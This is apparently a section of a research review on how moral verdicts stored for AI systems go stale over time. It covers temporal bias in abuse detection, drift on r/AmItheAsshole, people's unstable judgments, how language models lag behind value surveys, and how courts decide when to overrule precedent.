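Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, used five collections of social media posts that people had labelled abusive or not. They trained some models on a random selection of the posts and tested them on the rest. They trained others on the oldest posts and tested them on the newest. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the abusive and harmless classes. For the abusive class, F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are abusive with the share of abusive posts that the model flags.

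| Collection | Period covered | Random test posts | Newest test posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |

The 17-point loss in the first row partly reflects a change of topic. When Jin and colleagues examined the newest posts in that collection, they found that many of the abusive ones were about contestants on *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking programme that hardly featured in the older posts. A model whose training data lacked the contestants' names missed insults aimed at them, while the human labellers knew the programme and recognised the insults. The Chinese collection covers a much longer period and lost less than a point, perhaps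 because its creators had searched for general terms such as "feminism" and so collected fewer posts about passing events.

Jin and colleagues conclude that changing topics caused most of the loss. This is plausible, but their own test only partly supports it. When they deleted the topic words from the first collection and repeated the test with a stronger model, that model's loss shrank by about a quarter, from 12.9 points to 9.7. The remaining loss might come from topics that the deletion missed or from other changes in language, but the researchers say they looked only at topics.

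The remainder can't be attributed to changing morals, because the experiment varies the date of the posts and nobody judged any post a second time. The labellers presumably judged a collection's old and new posts in a single campaign, applying one standard to both. Even if attitudes to sexist jokes had changed completely over those 33 months, the labels would hardly reflect it.

The same confusion could easily arise with moral verdicts. A model trained on Scruples, whose stories end in April 2019, might do badly on stories from 2020 because they concern masks and cancelled weddings. A developer who saw the drop in accuracy might pay for thousands of new judgments of the old stories, when adding some stories about the pandemic to the training data would have been enough.

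### Verdicts on a growing forum

r/AmItheAsshole looks like a good place to search for drift, since every comment has a date. A researcher could count the share of verdicts that blame the author in each year and plot the result. There doesn't seem to be a published series of this kind, and totals from different studies are a poor substitute for one.

*Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) counts 1,260,818 verdicts on 7,500 posts. About 36% of these verdicts blame the post's author, alone or along with everyone else. Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, found that the community blamed the author in 22% of 33,421 posts. The first figure is a share of comments and the second a share of posts. Betti and colleagues weighted each comment by its upvotes and gave each post the winning verdict, so a post where 40%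 of the weighted vote blames the author counts the same as one where nobody does. This difference in counting could account for the entire gap, so the two figures alone don't show that the forum became kinder.

Even a consistent series would mix changes in the judges with changes in the stories. Betti and colleagues found that men who posted on the forum had 2.2 times the odds of women of receiving a negative verdict, apparently more because they told different stories than because of prejudice. The researchers paired stories by men with similar stories by women, and human raters checked a sample of the pairs. The difference in blame was close to zero among the pairs that raters found similar and large among those they didn't.

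The stories posted in 2018 and 2022 could differ, just as those by men and women do. If more people started posting stories in which they had obviously done nothing wrong, the share of "not the asshole" verdicts would rise even if standards stayed the same. A researcher could match old stories to similar new ones, but would have to discard most of the data. Betti and colleagues found a match for only 6% of the stories by men at the matching setting they examined most closely, and their raters judged only about six in ten of the sampled pairs to be similar.

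The membership of the forum changes too. Suppose younger members approve of the parent's evening cannabis at a rate of 80% and everyone else at 50%. If younger members make up 30% of the forum, overall approval is

0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 50% = 59%.

If their share grows to 40%, it becomes

0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 50% = 62%.

Approval has gone up three points even though nobody has changed their mind, because the younger group's share grew by 10 percentage points and its approval rate is 30 points higher than the older group's (0.10 × 30 = 3). For this shift alone to raise approval by ten points, the younger share would have to grow by about 33 percentage points.

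The makeup of a national population would take decades to change substantially, but a website's can change much faster. Diggit Magazine's *r/AmItheAsshole* reports that the forum had 35,000 members in January 2018 and 2.1 million in June 2020. Even if all the original members stayed, they made up less than 2% of the forum by June 2020. Lourie and colleagues gathered the Scruples stories in the middle of this growth, so a similar collection from eighteen months later would have sampled a largely different crowd.

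Long-standing members thought they saw the effect. According to Diggit Magazine, one of them noticed in late 2018 that posts whose writers were at fault fared differently from the rest, and suspected that newcomers were upvoting posters they sided with, although the rules asked members to upvote interesting posts. Others blamed YouTubers for sending teenagers to the forum, and a later complaint that the forum's values had departed from those of most people became its most upvoted post. These suspicions come from people who missed the old forum, so they are weak evidence that the verdicts changed, though both suspected causes are plausible.

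A change in r/AmItheAsshole's membership can make an old verdict out of date for a developer who wants to know how its members would judge the same case today. If the developer is using the forum to estimate what the American public thinks, the rise from 59% to 62% is a measurement error.

A researcher who knows the judges' ages can remove this kind of error by calculating approval at both dates as if the younger share had stayed at 30%. In the example, that gives 59% both times. Betti and colleagues couldn't do this because Reddit keeps upvoters' identities private, and they had to assume that a random sample of the same population judged every story. The adjustment is sometimes possible for commenters. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) uses 126,716 comments from 18,111 people of known age and gender, made on posts from 2018 to 2022. Those people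 are a tiny and perhaps unusual part of the forum, and a nineteen-year-old who arrived through YouTube may differ from one who was there in 2018. Still, data like these would allow a much better series than raw counts.

Extending the series would be harder because Reddit restricted access to its data in the summer of 2023, as *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025) describes. The Pushshift archive, which much Reddit research depended on, shut down and later reopened only to moderators.

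### People who change their own answers

All of this assumes that each judge has one settled opinion on a given date. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Moral Change or Noise?* by repeatedly asking people the same moral questions over up to two weeks. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) had done something similar with fewer than 50 participants per study.

Participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes, and how much longer the patient would live with a transplant. Each session had 60 choices. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the position of the patients shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them. In two of the six, seven facts favoured one patient and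 one favoured the other. In two more, two facts favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the hardest two, the facts split four against four.

The researchers started with 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. The people excluded were probably less careful, so the results may understate how unsteady people's judgments are in general.

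Keswani and colleagues measured response stability, the share of times a participant gave their more common answer to a repeated pair of patients. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose the same patient eight times scores 0.8. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent on pairs that were hard by their own standards, and those who weighed more facts were less consistent than those who relied on a few.

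These figures would be alarming if a collection recorded each person's verdict once and treated it as fixed, but they matter less for a group's average. Suppose 60% of people favour an option, and everyone accidentally gives the opposite answer one time in ten. Then 58% will choose it on Monday and 58% on Friday, though 18% of people will have given different answers on the two days. If the accidents stay equally common, they look like drift only to someone who follows individuals, because the overall share doesn't change.

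The second measure, model stability, concerns how people decide. For each participant and session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the participant's choices from the patients' characteristics. They then ran the models from two sessions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the stability is 0.6. Stability was slightly lower for sessions further apart in time, with a statistically significant correlation of −0.12.

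Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on each measure, which gives four groups.

| Repeated answers | Fitted model | Participants | What happened over the sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| steady | steady | 147 | relied on fewer facts than the others at first, and then on fewer still |
| steady | unsteady | 49 | began with more facts and narrowed them down |
| unsteady | steady | 55 | used many facts throughout |
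| unsteady | unsteady | 153 | used the most facts throughout and kept changing their weights |

These groups are easy to overinterpret. A split at the median labels about half the participants unsteady, however steady people are overall. The two measures also overlap. Someone who applies one fixed principle but makes careless mistakes will produce a somewhat different model each session, since each model learns from only 60 choices. This may partly explain why the measures correlate at 0.65. The researchers' evidence that the last group kept changing its weights is a running total of changes, which can only go up from one session to the next.

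When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices and tested it on that person's other choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. They also trained a version of GPT-2, an older language model, on everyone's choices together. Its gap was only 5 points, but it made more errors than the small networks for every group.

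They also trained a network on one session and measured its errors on the later ones. For the group that was unsteady on both measures, the increase in errors over time was statistically significant in three of the four tests and just short of significance in the fourth. This is the most interesting result for stored verdicts, because constant carelessness would make a network inaccurate from the beginning but wouldn't make it get worse. Something about these people was changing over the sessions, though they may just have been getting tired and making more mistakes.

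### Reflection or fatigue

A participant might weigh eight facts in the first session and only two in the last. She may have worked out, after a few hundred choices, that only waiting time and years of life gained matter to her, in which case the later answers are better evidence of her values. Or she may have been bored and picked two facts that were quick to check, in which case the earlier answers are better evidence. Her choices are the same either way, so statistical analysis of them can't show a developer which answers to use.

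The stability score is even less informative than the choices. A participant who picks one patient five times, reconsiders, and then picks the other patient five times scores 0.5, as does one who alternates throughout. The order of the answers would distinguish these two participants, but even a single switch could mean that the participant had adopted a shortcut.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect reasons as well as choices. They asked participants to explain how they decided only at the end of the study, and only if they had completed all five sessions. Those explanations can show what participants think their method is, but the researchers would have needed to ask at the beginning as well to show that the method changed, and why. It would probably help to show people their two conflicting answers after a rest and ask which one they stand by. Participants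 could then reject a later answer they gave because they were tired, or defend it if they had changed their minds.

A two-week study can't show how verdicts change over years, as Keswani and colleagues acknowledge. There was no generational turnover in that time, and no participant's state changed its laws in a way that bears on who should get a kidney. Participants who wavered may still give the same mixture of answers in 2035, while the steadiest may have reversed their views by then. The study does give a rough estimate of the ordinary short-term variation in people's answers, which a longer study would have to subtract before calling any change drift. That estimate may not apply exactly to the cannabis case, because most people have never thought about allocating kidneys but many already have a view about drugs.

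### Answers written by language models

In any new round of judgments, a paid worker can paste the case into a chatbot and submit its verdict, which wasn't a problem with the workers of 2019. It is unclear how often this happens with moral questions, but even a modest rate could ruin a test of drift.

Take the fall in approval from 60% to 50% again. Suppose that a fifth of the new answers come from a chatbot that learned the old majority view and always answers "acceptable". The researcher will record

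0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 100% = 60%,

and conclude that nothing has changed. A chatbot with more recent or more lenient views could equally create drift where there was none. More judges wouldn't help, since the error stays the same size however many people take part.

A chatbot can influence workers even if they don't copy its answers. Chen and colleagues found that seeing only percentages from strangers on Reddit shifted some people's judgments within minutes, so a confidently worded paragraph from a chatbot could plausibly do the same.

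Attention checks offer little protection against workers who use language models to answer, because the checks catch people who haven't read the question, and a model can pass them. Unusual agreement might be a better warning. Galarnyk and colleagues found that the models agreed with each other more than the human workers did, and that the models' answers were closest to those of younger and better-off people. If a second round of the 400 rules shows much less disagreement than the first, language models may have supplied some of the answers. The safest design is probably to have some of the judges answer in a supervised room without a phone, and to compare their verdicts with those of the people who answered at home.

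## How old attitudes persist in trained models

Deleting a record from the dataset after training doesn't change the model, because training blends the verdicts. Even if a developer removed every record about the parent and the cannabis and retrained from scratch, the new model would still produce an answer based on related cases.

The blending also loses the dates of the verdicts. Suppose a model learns from *n*₁ records that call an act wrong and *n*₂ records that call the same act acceptable. Training pushes the probability *p* of answering "wrong" towards the value that makes *n*₁ log *p* + *n*₂ log(1 − *p*) as large as possible, which is

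*p* = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂).

The formula gives every record equal weight, whatever its date. If 900 records come from 2005, when 80% of judges said "wrong", and 300 come from 2025, when 40% did, then *p* = (720 + 120) / 1,200 = 70%. If opinion changed at a steady rate over those twenty years, 70% is also the share who would have said "wrong" in 2010, the average date of the records. In this simple case, the model gives the opinion of the average year in its data, not the latest year.

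Real text contains clues to its date, and a model can learn from them. A story that mentions cannabis gummies is probably more recent than one that mentions reefers, and the model may give different verdicts on the two. A user might therefore try to get a current judgment by putting the year in the question.

### How far models lag behind surveys

Daryani and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. They used the 40 countries whose movements they had traced through waves 4 to 7 (rounds of national surveys) of the World Values Survey. Each model answered ten of the survey's questions, about topics such as religion, trust and the qualities children should learn at home. Two of the questions resemble stored moral verdicts because they ask for a rating, from 1 to 10, of how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are.

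The models estimated what share of a population would choose each answer. One version of the prompt named no country, another named the country, and a third named the country and the survey year. The researchers ran each query ten times, averaged the estimates, and plotted them on the same two-axis map as the real survey answers. This measures how well a model estimates public opinion, but a model that does this well could still give an outdated verdict when a user asks whether something is wrong.

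When the prompt named only the country, the models came fairly close to its latest surveyed position. The average error ranged from 0.15 units on the map for Gemini to 0.24 for Qwen. For comparison, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. The models did worse on changes in a country's position.

| Model | Average lag behind the latest survey | Countries where the latest survey fits best | Share of real change captured | Reversals reproduced |
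| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 56% | 56% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 58% | 68% | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 42% | 58% | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 36% | 45% | 1 of 6 |

The researchers measured the lag for the 36 countries whose attitudes had shifted noticeably. They took each model's answer to the prompt without a year, found the past survey it matched best, and counted the years from that survey to the country's latest one.

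These lags are less reliable than they look, because an error in placing a country can make the model look behind the latest survey but never ahead of it. Of the 36 countries, 22 had three surveys and 14 had four. A program that picked one of each country's surveys at random would lag by about 1.2 surveys on average and would pick the latest for about 30% of countries. Claude lagged by 0.97 surveys (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.25), which is hard to distinguish from random picking. Gemini and Qwen lagged by about 0.7, clearly less than random picking would produce.

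The direction of the errors also counts against the idea that models are simply out of date. Most of the countries moved towards secular values and self-expression, so an outdated model should place them too low on both axes. Claude, Gemini and GPT did place countries slightly too close to the traditional end, but Claude and GPT placed them too high on self-expression, and Qwen placed them too high on both axes. On how justifiable homosexuality is, the models' estimates averaged 4.3 out of 10 across countries, compared with 3.6 among the people surveyed. The two averages cover slightly different sets of countries, but the gap suggests that the models overestimate tolerance. Earlier studies cited by Daryani and colleagues found that models' opinions often resemble those of Americans and Protestant Europeans. A model that attributes some of that outlook to every country could seem too modern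 in one place and outdated in another.

The evidence that models understate change is stronger. The researchers named each survey year in turn and measured how much the model's estimate for each country changed between its first and last surveys. For the ten countries where opinion had moved in a fairly steady direction, the typical model's estimates changed about half as much as real opinion did. This could happen if a model's answer for any year mixes that year's opinion with the average of all years, because its estimates for 1999 and 2020 would then both be too near the average and too close together. Across all 36 countries, though, only Claude and GPT understated change by a statistically significant amount.

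The models also overstated change in the four countries that had barely moved. The median real movement there was 0.10 units, while the models' median movements ranged from 0.11 to 0.17. Four countries are too few for a firm conclusion, but a model that moves every country a moderate distance in the usual direction would produce both errors.

Daryani and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the order of each model's changes between surveys. If a model places a country's changes in the right periods, they should match the survey data better in their original order than when shuffled. Gemini passed every version of this test, Claude and GPT passed some, and Qwen passed none, although it had captured the largest share of the total change. Qwen's answers seem to reflect the general trend towards modern values more than the history of any particular country.

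Reversals were hardest for the models to reproduce. Seven countries had appeared to reverse course, and a second measure of values confirmed six of them: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. A model counted as reproducing a reversal if it turned sharply at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance. The four models succeeded in 4 of 24 attempts across the six countries. Claude's path for Zimbabwe reversed direction almost completely in the correct year but covered only 19% of the distance. A maintainer therefore probably couldn't rely on a model to reveal the recent fall in Americans' acceptance of same-sex relations.

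Naming the year of the latest survey did not bring the models' answers closer to that survey's results. The average error changed by less than 0.01 units for every model. A large effect would have been surprising, since a prompt without a year already implies the present, but naming the year should have helped a lagging model somewhat. Adding "in 2026" to a question about the parent is therefore unlikely to be enough to get a current verdict.

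### A finding that models are up to date

A study from the previous year seems to contradict this. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models with waves 5, 6 and 7 of the same survey and found GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 closest to wave 7, the most recent. They used 75 questions that appear in all three waves. For a question with *N* answer options, the score was

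1 − *W* / (*N* − 1),

where *W* is the average number of steps along the scale by which answers would have to move to turn the model's estimate into the country's real result. A perfect match scores 1.

The two studies agree more than their summaries suggest. Liu and colleagues averaged over countries, and when Daryani and colleagues did the same, all four of their models also came closest to the latest survey wave. The lag appeared when Daryani and colleagues looked for the best-matching wave in each country. For example, a model could be 0.10 units from the latest survey and 0.30 from the previous one in one country, but 0.20 and 0.15 in each of two others. The latest survey would then be closer on average (0.17 versus 0.20 units), although the older one fits better in two of the three countries.

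The choice of countries may also have favored wave 7 over the earlier waves. Liu and colleagues used wave 7 data to select countries, keeping only those whose opinions the model matched about as well as the average of all human answers did. This left six countries for GPT-5 and seven for DeepSeek-R1. Because the models fell short of that standard in most countries, the filter tended to keep those where a model had done unusually well on wave 7. Some of that success will have been luck, which wouldn't extend to the earlier waves.

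Neither study can show that a model is up to date. The latest American survey that Daryani and colleagues used dates from 2017, so a model that matched it perfectly might not reflect the peak in acceptance of same-sex relations in 2022 or the decline since.

### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers have built models from old text alone, which removes almost all newer verdicts from the training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. The text stops at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date. Ranke-4B is a family of smaller models from the University of Zurich. According to daily.dev, their training text ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946, depending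 on the version. Asking all five the same moral question could show how the answer changes as later text is added.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives the most direct record of what such training does. It describes training two Polish models on text from before 1918 and prompting them with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase that newspapers of the period used. Both continued in the style of a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The larger one wrote what looked like population analysis but invented the numbers, giving a figure of 700,000 foreign Jews three lines from a figure of 82,000 Jews in the whole province.

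Given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model produced a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. These single samples don't show how often the prejudice appears, but they are enough to show that a harmless answer to one prompt is poor evidence that an attitude is absent. A developer checking whether a model has dropped an old verdict should ask about the subject directly and in the vocabulary of the time.

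In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people each talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5, then predict whether the model would call each of four morally contested situations good, bad or neither, and what reason it would give. People tend to think that earlier generations were more moral than their own. This belief weakened more among those who had talked to talkie, presumably because some of its verdicts were worse than they had expected. But talkie is also smaller and less fluent than GPT-5.5, and Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date.

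Current models also contain old attitudes. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to the right answer. Commercial models did better when they had to write an answer, though none was fully convincing. The test covers much more than morality, but a commercial model that can write a passable answer as if from 1880 has evidently kept a good deal of the period's outlook. In ordinary use, newer text and later training mostly keep that outlook out of the model's answers.

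### What an archive can show about past opinion

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues against treating talkie's verdict on an act as the verdict of people in 1930. Historical language models reflect the texts that survive, which depend on who could write, which kinds of writing reached print, and what libraries kept. The paper separates claims about texts, about how a subject was discussed in a period, and about a population, and examines which of them a model can support.

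A verdict of "wrong" on the cannabis case would be fair evidence that disapproving passages are common in talkie's training text. A historian would also need to know that the collection covers the period's publications well before concluding that writers of the 1920s generally took this view. She would need evidence about people who never published anything to conclude that most parents in 1930 would have agreed. Opinion polls could supply that evidence only for later years, because modern polling began in the mid-1930s.

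In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the characters that the model talkie produced had professions such as physician, journalist and gentleman, and a surprising number lived in London. This suggests that some people's views are missing from the model. A farm labourer's opinion of a neighbour's habits, for example, is unlikely to have much influence on its answers.

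The objection is strong against using these models to measure past public opinion. It is weaker against using them as evidence of how training works, because the Polish models reproduced the prejudices of their sources whether or not most Poles shared them. The objection also applies to modern models, since people who write a lot online differ from people who don't, but a researcher can compare a modern model with a survey and measure the error.

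### Correcting a trained model

A developer who finds an outdated verdict in a model can train a new model, train the existing one further, edit it, or leave it unchanged and supply newer cases with each question. No published test seems to compare all four on the same outdated moral verdicts, so most of the evidence is indirect.

Training a new model from scratch is the most thorough remedy, but it depends on keeping the unwanted material out. Levine and colleagues tried to exclude everything written after 1930 from talkie's training data, using a program that looked for anachronistic phrases. An earlier version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws, and the released version has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from modern documents with the wrong date, or from old books with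 modern introductions. A developer who wanted to exclude old attitudes from a new model would face a similar problem, because recent text includes many reprints and quotations of older writing, as well as work by people who still hold old views.

Filtering by date also removes useful material. The researchers trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation as talkie, but on modern web text. It beat talkie on standard tests, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad scans and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. Someone who discarded all text from before 2020 would have cleaner files, but would probably still lose a lot of knowledge along with the old verdicts.

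Further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, called fine-tuning, is much cheaper. The model sees only the new records during fine-tuning, so the old ones no longer offset them. In the example with 1,200 records and a 70% chance of "wrong", a developer who added new records to the old ones, with 40% of the new judges saying "wrong", would need 2,400 of them to bring the chance down to 50%. The drawback of fine-tuning is that the model's other answers may also change unless the developer mixes in examples of those too.

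The later stages of talkie's training illustrate this side effect. Its makers first fine-tuned it on old reference works, including an etiquette manual from 1859. They then had it answer many requests and trained it towards the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated more highly. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. But this stage also unintentionally taught an earlier version to answer in the style of modern internet lists. Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period, so its moral verdicts don't purely reflect 1930 either. A developer who used one model to teach another up-to-date verdicts could likewise pass on the first model's other habits, and perhaps its own outdated attitudes.

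Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning already keeps models fairly current, because the people who rate answers for AI companies reward present-day views. That is plausible, but they tested only finished models. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning would show whether its current views came from the raters or from more recent training text.

Model editing aims to be more precise. An editing program looks for the numbers in the model that most affect one association, such as the link between a company and its chief executive, and calculates a small change to them that produces a new answer. The developer then checks that the new answer survives rewording and that unrelated answers stay the same. This suits facts with one subject and one correct answer. The verdict on the parent depends on many associations, and it is unclear which ones to change. Weakening the link between cannabis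 and wrongdoing might also make the model more lenient about driving after smoking. If the developer changes only the answer about the parent, the model might still apply the old verdict to a babysitter who does the same thing.

It is also hard to tell whether an edit has removed an attitude or only hidden it. Daryani and colleagues say of their own results that a model that fails to describe the past when someone names a year may still contain the information in a form that a simple prompt doesn't reach. They argue that a model needs some record of how a society changed as well as its current position. An edit that actually erased the old verdict would remove part of that record, and the model could no longer tell a user what people thought in 2019.

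Adding newer cases to the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a maintainer can undo it at any time. Liu and colleagues tested a similar method, but to match the views of a country rather than a period. They told eight models to answer as people from a given country would, and in some runs added that country's real results on five other survey questions. For China, the average score rose from 0.812 with no instructions to 0.836 with the country named and 0.860 with the real results added. Writing the whole prompt in Chinese raised it to 0.877.

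The same method helped less for Germany. Naming the country raised the average from 0.841 to 0.861, but adding real German results in English left it at 0.858, and DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 0.888 to 0.858. Accurate examples can evidently make a model's estimates worse. These examples concerned other questions, so a repository that holds the parent's own case with a new verdict should do better. A developer can also make the retrieved verdicts binding, as Chen and Zhang did, so that the model no longer chooses between "wrong" and "acceptable". It still chooses which precedents apply, however, and an attitude left over from training could affect that choice.

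## Overruling a stored verdict

When maintainers add a new verdict on the parent and the cannabis to a repository, the old one usually stays in the file. A program may retrieve both, so it needs a way to choose between them. A court can follow a precedent, distinguish it, or, if it has the authority, overrule it. Distinguishing a precedent means finding a relevant difference between the old case and the new one, so that the old decision stands but doesn't apply to the new one. An overruled precedent no longer guides later cases.

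Distinguishing is milder than overruling and is often the right remedy. If the 2019 judges objected because the parent was breaking the law, a parent in a state that has since legalised cannabis is in a different position, so nobody has to call the old verdict mistaken. Distinguishing works badly when the facts are the same and only the attitude has changed.

From the late nineteenth century until 1966, the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, could not overrule its own decisions. Reed (2023), in *Departing from Precedent*, recalls the "judicial gymnastics" that followed, as judges looked for differences between the case in front of them and precedents they disliked. Some of these distinctions were weak, and relying on them damaged the certainty that the rule was supposed to protect. Chen and Zhang's binding procedure encourages the same behaviour, because a decision-maker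 can avoid following an old verdict only by marking it "not applicable". If they mark it that way because they disagree with it, later readers of the file will wrongly believe that the facts of the two cases were different.

### When courts overrule

The House of Lords (1966) changed its practice so that it would still treat its earlier decisions as normally binding, but depart from one "when it appears right to do so". The judges promised to bear in mind the danger of upsetting existing contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law. The change applied only to the House, and lower courts still had to follow the courts above them, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed fifty years later.

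The phrase "right to do so" gives judges little guidance on when to overrule a decision. A spokesman quoted in Papers Past's *Legal Precedent Rule Relaxed* gave the example of a decision influenced by outdated conditions. Rose (2022) notes that the statement is broadly worded but that judges have applied it narrowly, and cites guidelines telling them to use it sparingly and avoid upsetting legitimate expectations.

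According to Reed, the UK Supreme Court won't overrule a decision merely because today's judges would have decided it differently. If one majority could replace one reasonable view with another, a later majority could restore the original, and no question would ever be settled. The court normally sits in panels of five but convenes a larger panel when asked to depart from precedent, partly because a different five might have voted the other way.

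One of his examples is very close to a stale moral verdict. In 1985, the House of Lords held that how much a doctor tells a patient about risks is a matter of medical judgment. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned a woman whose diabetes made a large baby more likely. Her doctor had not told her that a large baby would make a vaginal delivery risky, or that she could have a caesarean instead. The Supreme Court abandoned the 1985 approach because patients had come to expect more information and a part in decisions about their treatment. Oken and Novack had recorded a related change among American doctors decades earlier, though it concerned telling patients their diagnoses rather than the risks of treatment.

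American courts use a longer list of criteria. The US Supreme Court's *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, considers five factors:

- how serious the error in the precedent was
- how good its reasoning was
- whether courts can apply its rule consistently and predictably
- whether it has distorted other areas of law
- whether people have arranged their affairs in reliance on it.

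The majority thought that all five factors favoured overruling *Roe v. Wade*. Hoyer (2026) treats the list as one five Justices could agree on, at least for that case. The US Supreme Court has already varied it, naming four factors in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026): the quality of the reasoning, consistency with other decisions, workability and reliance. The precedent in that case was *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had limited the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court had declined for years to extend it to new situations, so little of it was left to overrule by 2026.

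Some critics doubt that the factors have much influence on decisions. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues that the debate in *Dobbs* ultimately came down to how bad a reader thought *Roe* was. *A President Unbound*, a critique of the 2026 decision, says the Court gave little or no weight to standing by precedent. If they are right, a maintainer who borrows the list will get useful headings for explaining a decision, but not a method for reaching one.

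The American factors also suit moral verdicts less well than the British practice does. In *Dobbs*, the US Supreme Court held that it must not let public opinion influence whether it overrules a precedent, because its job is to interpret the law. But if a stored verdict is meant to represent what the public thinks, a change in public opinion is the best reason to replace it.

### *Bowers* and *Lawrence*

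In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the US Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a Georgia law that made oral and anal sex a crime. Police had arrested a man under the law in his own bedroom. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), two men challenged their convictions under a Texas law that applied only to same-sex couples. The nine Justices were divided over whether to follow *Bowers*, distinguish it or overrule it.

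Justice O'Connor distinguished *Bowers* rather than overruling it. Georgia's law had covered everyone, but the Texas law singled out gay people, so she would have struck down the Texas law as unequal treatment. Her approach would have overturned the two men's convictions, but a state could have kept its ban by extending it to all couples.

Five Justices overruled *Bowers*. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion argued that the 1986 majority had framed the question too narrowly and overstated how long American law had singled out homosexual conduct. He added that later decisions had weakened *Bowers*, that the number of states with sodomy laws had fallen from 25 to 13, and that nobody had relied on the ruling in a way that justified keeping it. Some of these arguments concern changes since 1986, but Kennedy concluded that *Bowers* had been wrong when it was decided.

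Three Justices would have followed *Bowers*. In dissent, Justice Scalia accused the majority of inconsistency because the Court had in 1992 treated fierce opposition to *Roe* as a reason to stand by it, and now treated criticism of *Bowers* as a reason to overrule it. He also thought the Court had overlooked how many laws and court decisions relied on the principle that a majority may ban conduct it considers immoral. His examples included a ruling that upheld Alabama's ban on selling sex toys. If attitudes were changing, he argued, the people could change the laws through their legislatures, as many states had already done.

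The last objection is the strongest when applied to stored verdicts. Two years before *Lawrence*, Gallup found that only 40% of Americans considered same-sex relations morally acceptable. If a body had overruled a stored "wrong" in 2003 and described the result as what Americans thought, it would have been replacing their judgment with its own. The objection is weaker in constitutional law, where a court's job arguably includes protecting people from a majority's moral disapproval.

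The British and American examples also involve different faults. According to the majority, *Bowers* was already wrong when the Court decided it. *Montgomery* mainly concerned a rule that no longer suited the society it governed. Maintainers who overrule a verdict should record which fault it had. If the verdict "wrong" never matched most people's view of the parent, the same annotators' other verdicts are suspect too. If it was accurate in 2019 and opinion then changed, the annotators made no mistake, and their verdicts on affairs or theft may still be good.

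### When a precedent forces an answer

Researchers in law and computer science have tried to state precisely when a precedent decides a new case. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) summarises and builds on one such account, the philosopher John Horty's result model. The model treats a case as a set of factors, which are facts that each favour one side. Under this model, a new case must have the same outcome as a precedent if it is at least as strong for the side that won the precedent.

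For moral verdicts, let *W*(*s*) be the factors in case *s* that count towards "wrong", and *A*(*s*) those that count towards "acceptable". If the verdict in *s* was "wrong", it forces "wrong" in a later case *t* when

*W*(*s*) ⊆ *W*(*t*) and *A*(*t*) ⊆ *A*(*s*),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The new case must have every factor that counted against the old conduct, and no factor in its favour that the old case lacked. For a verdict of "acceptable", *W* and *A* change places.

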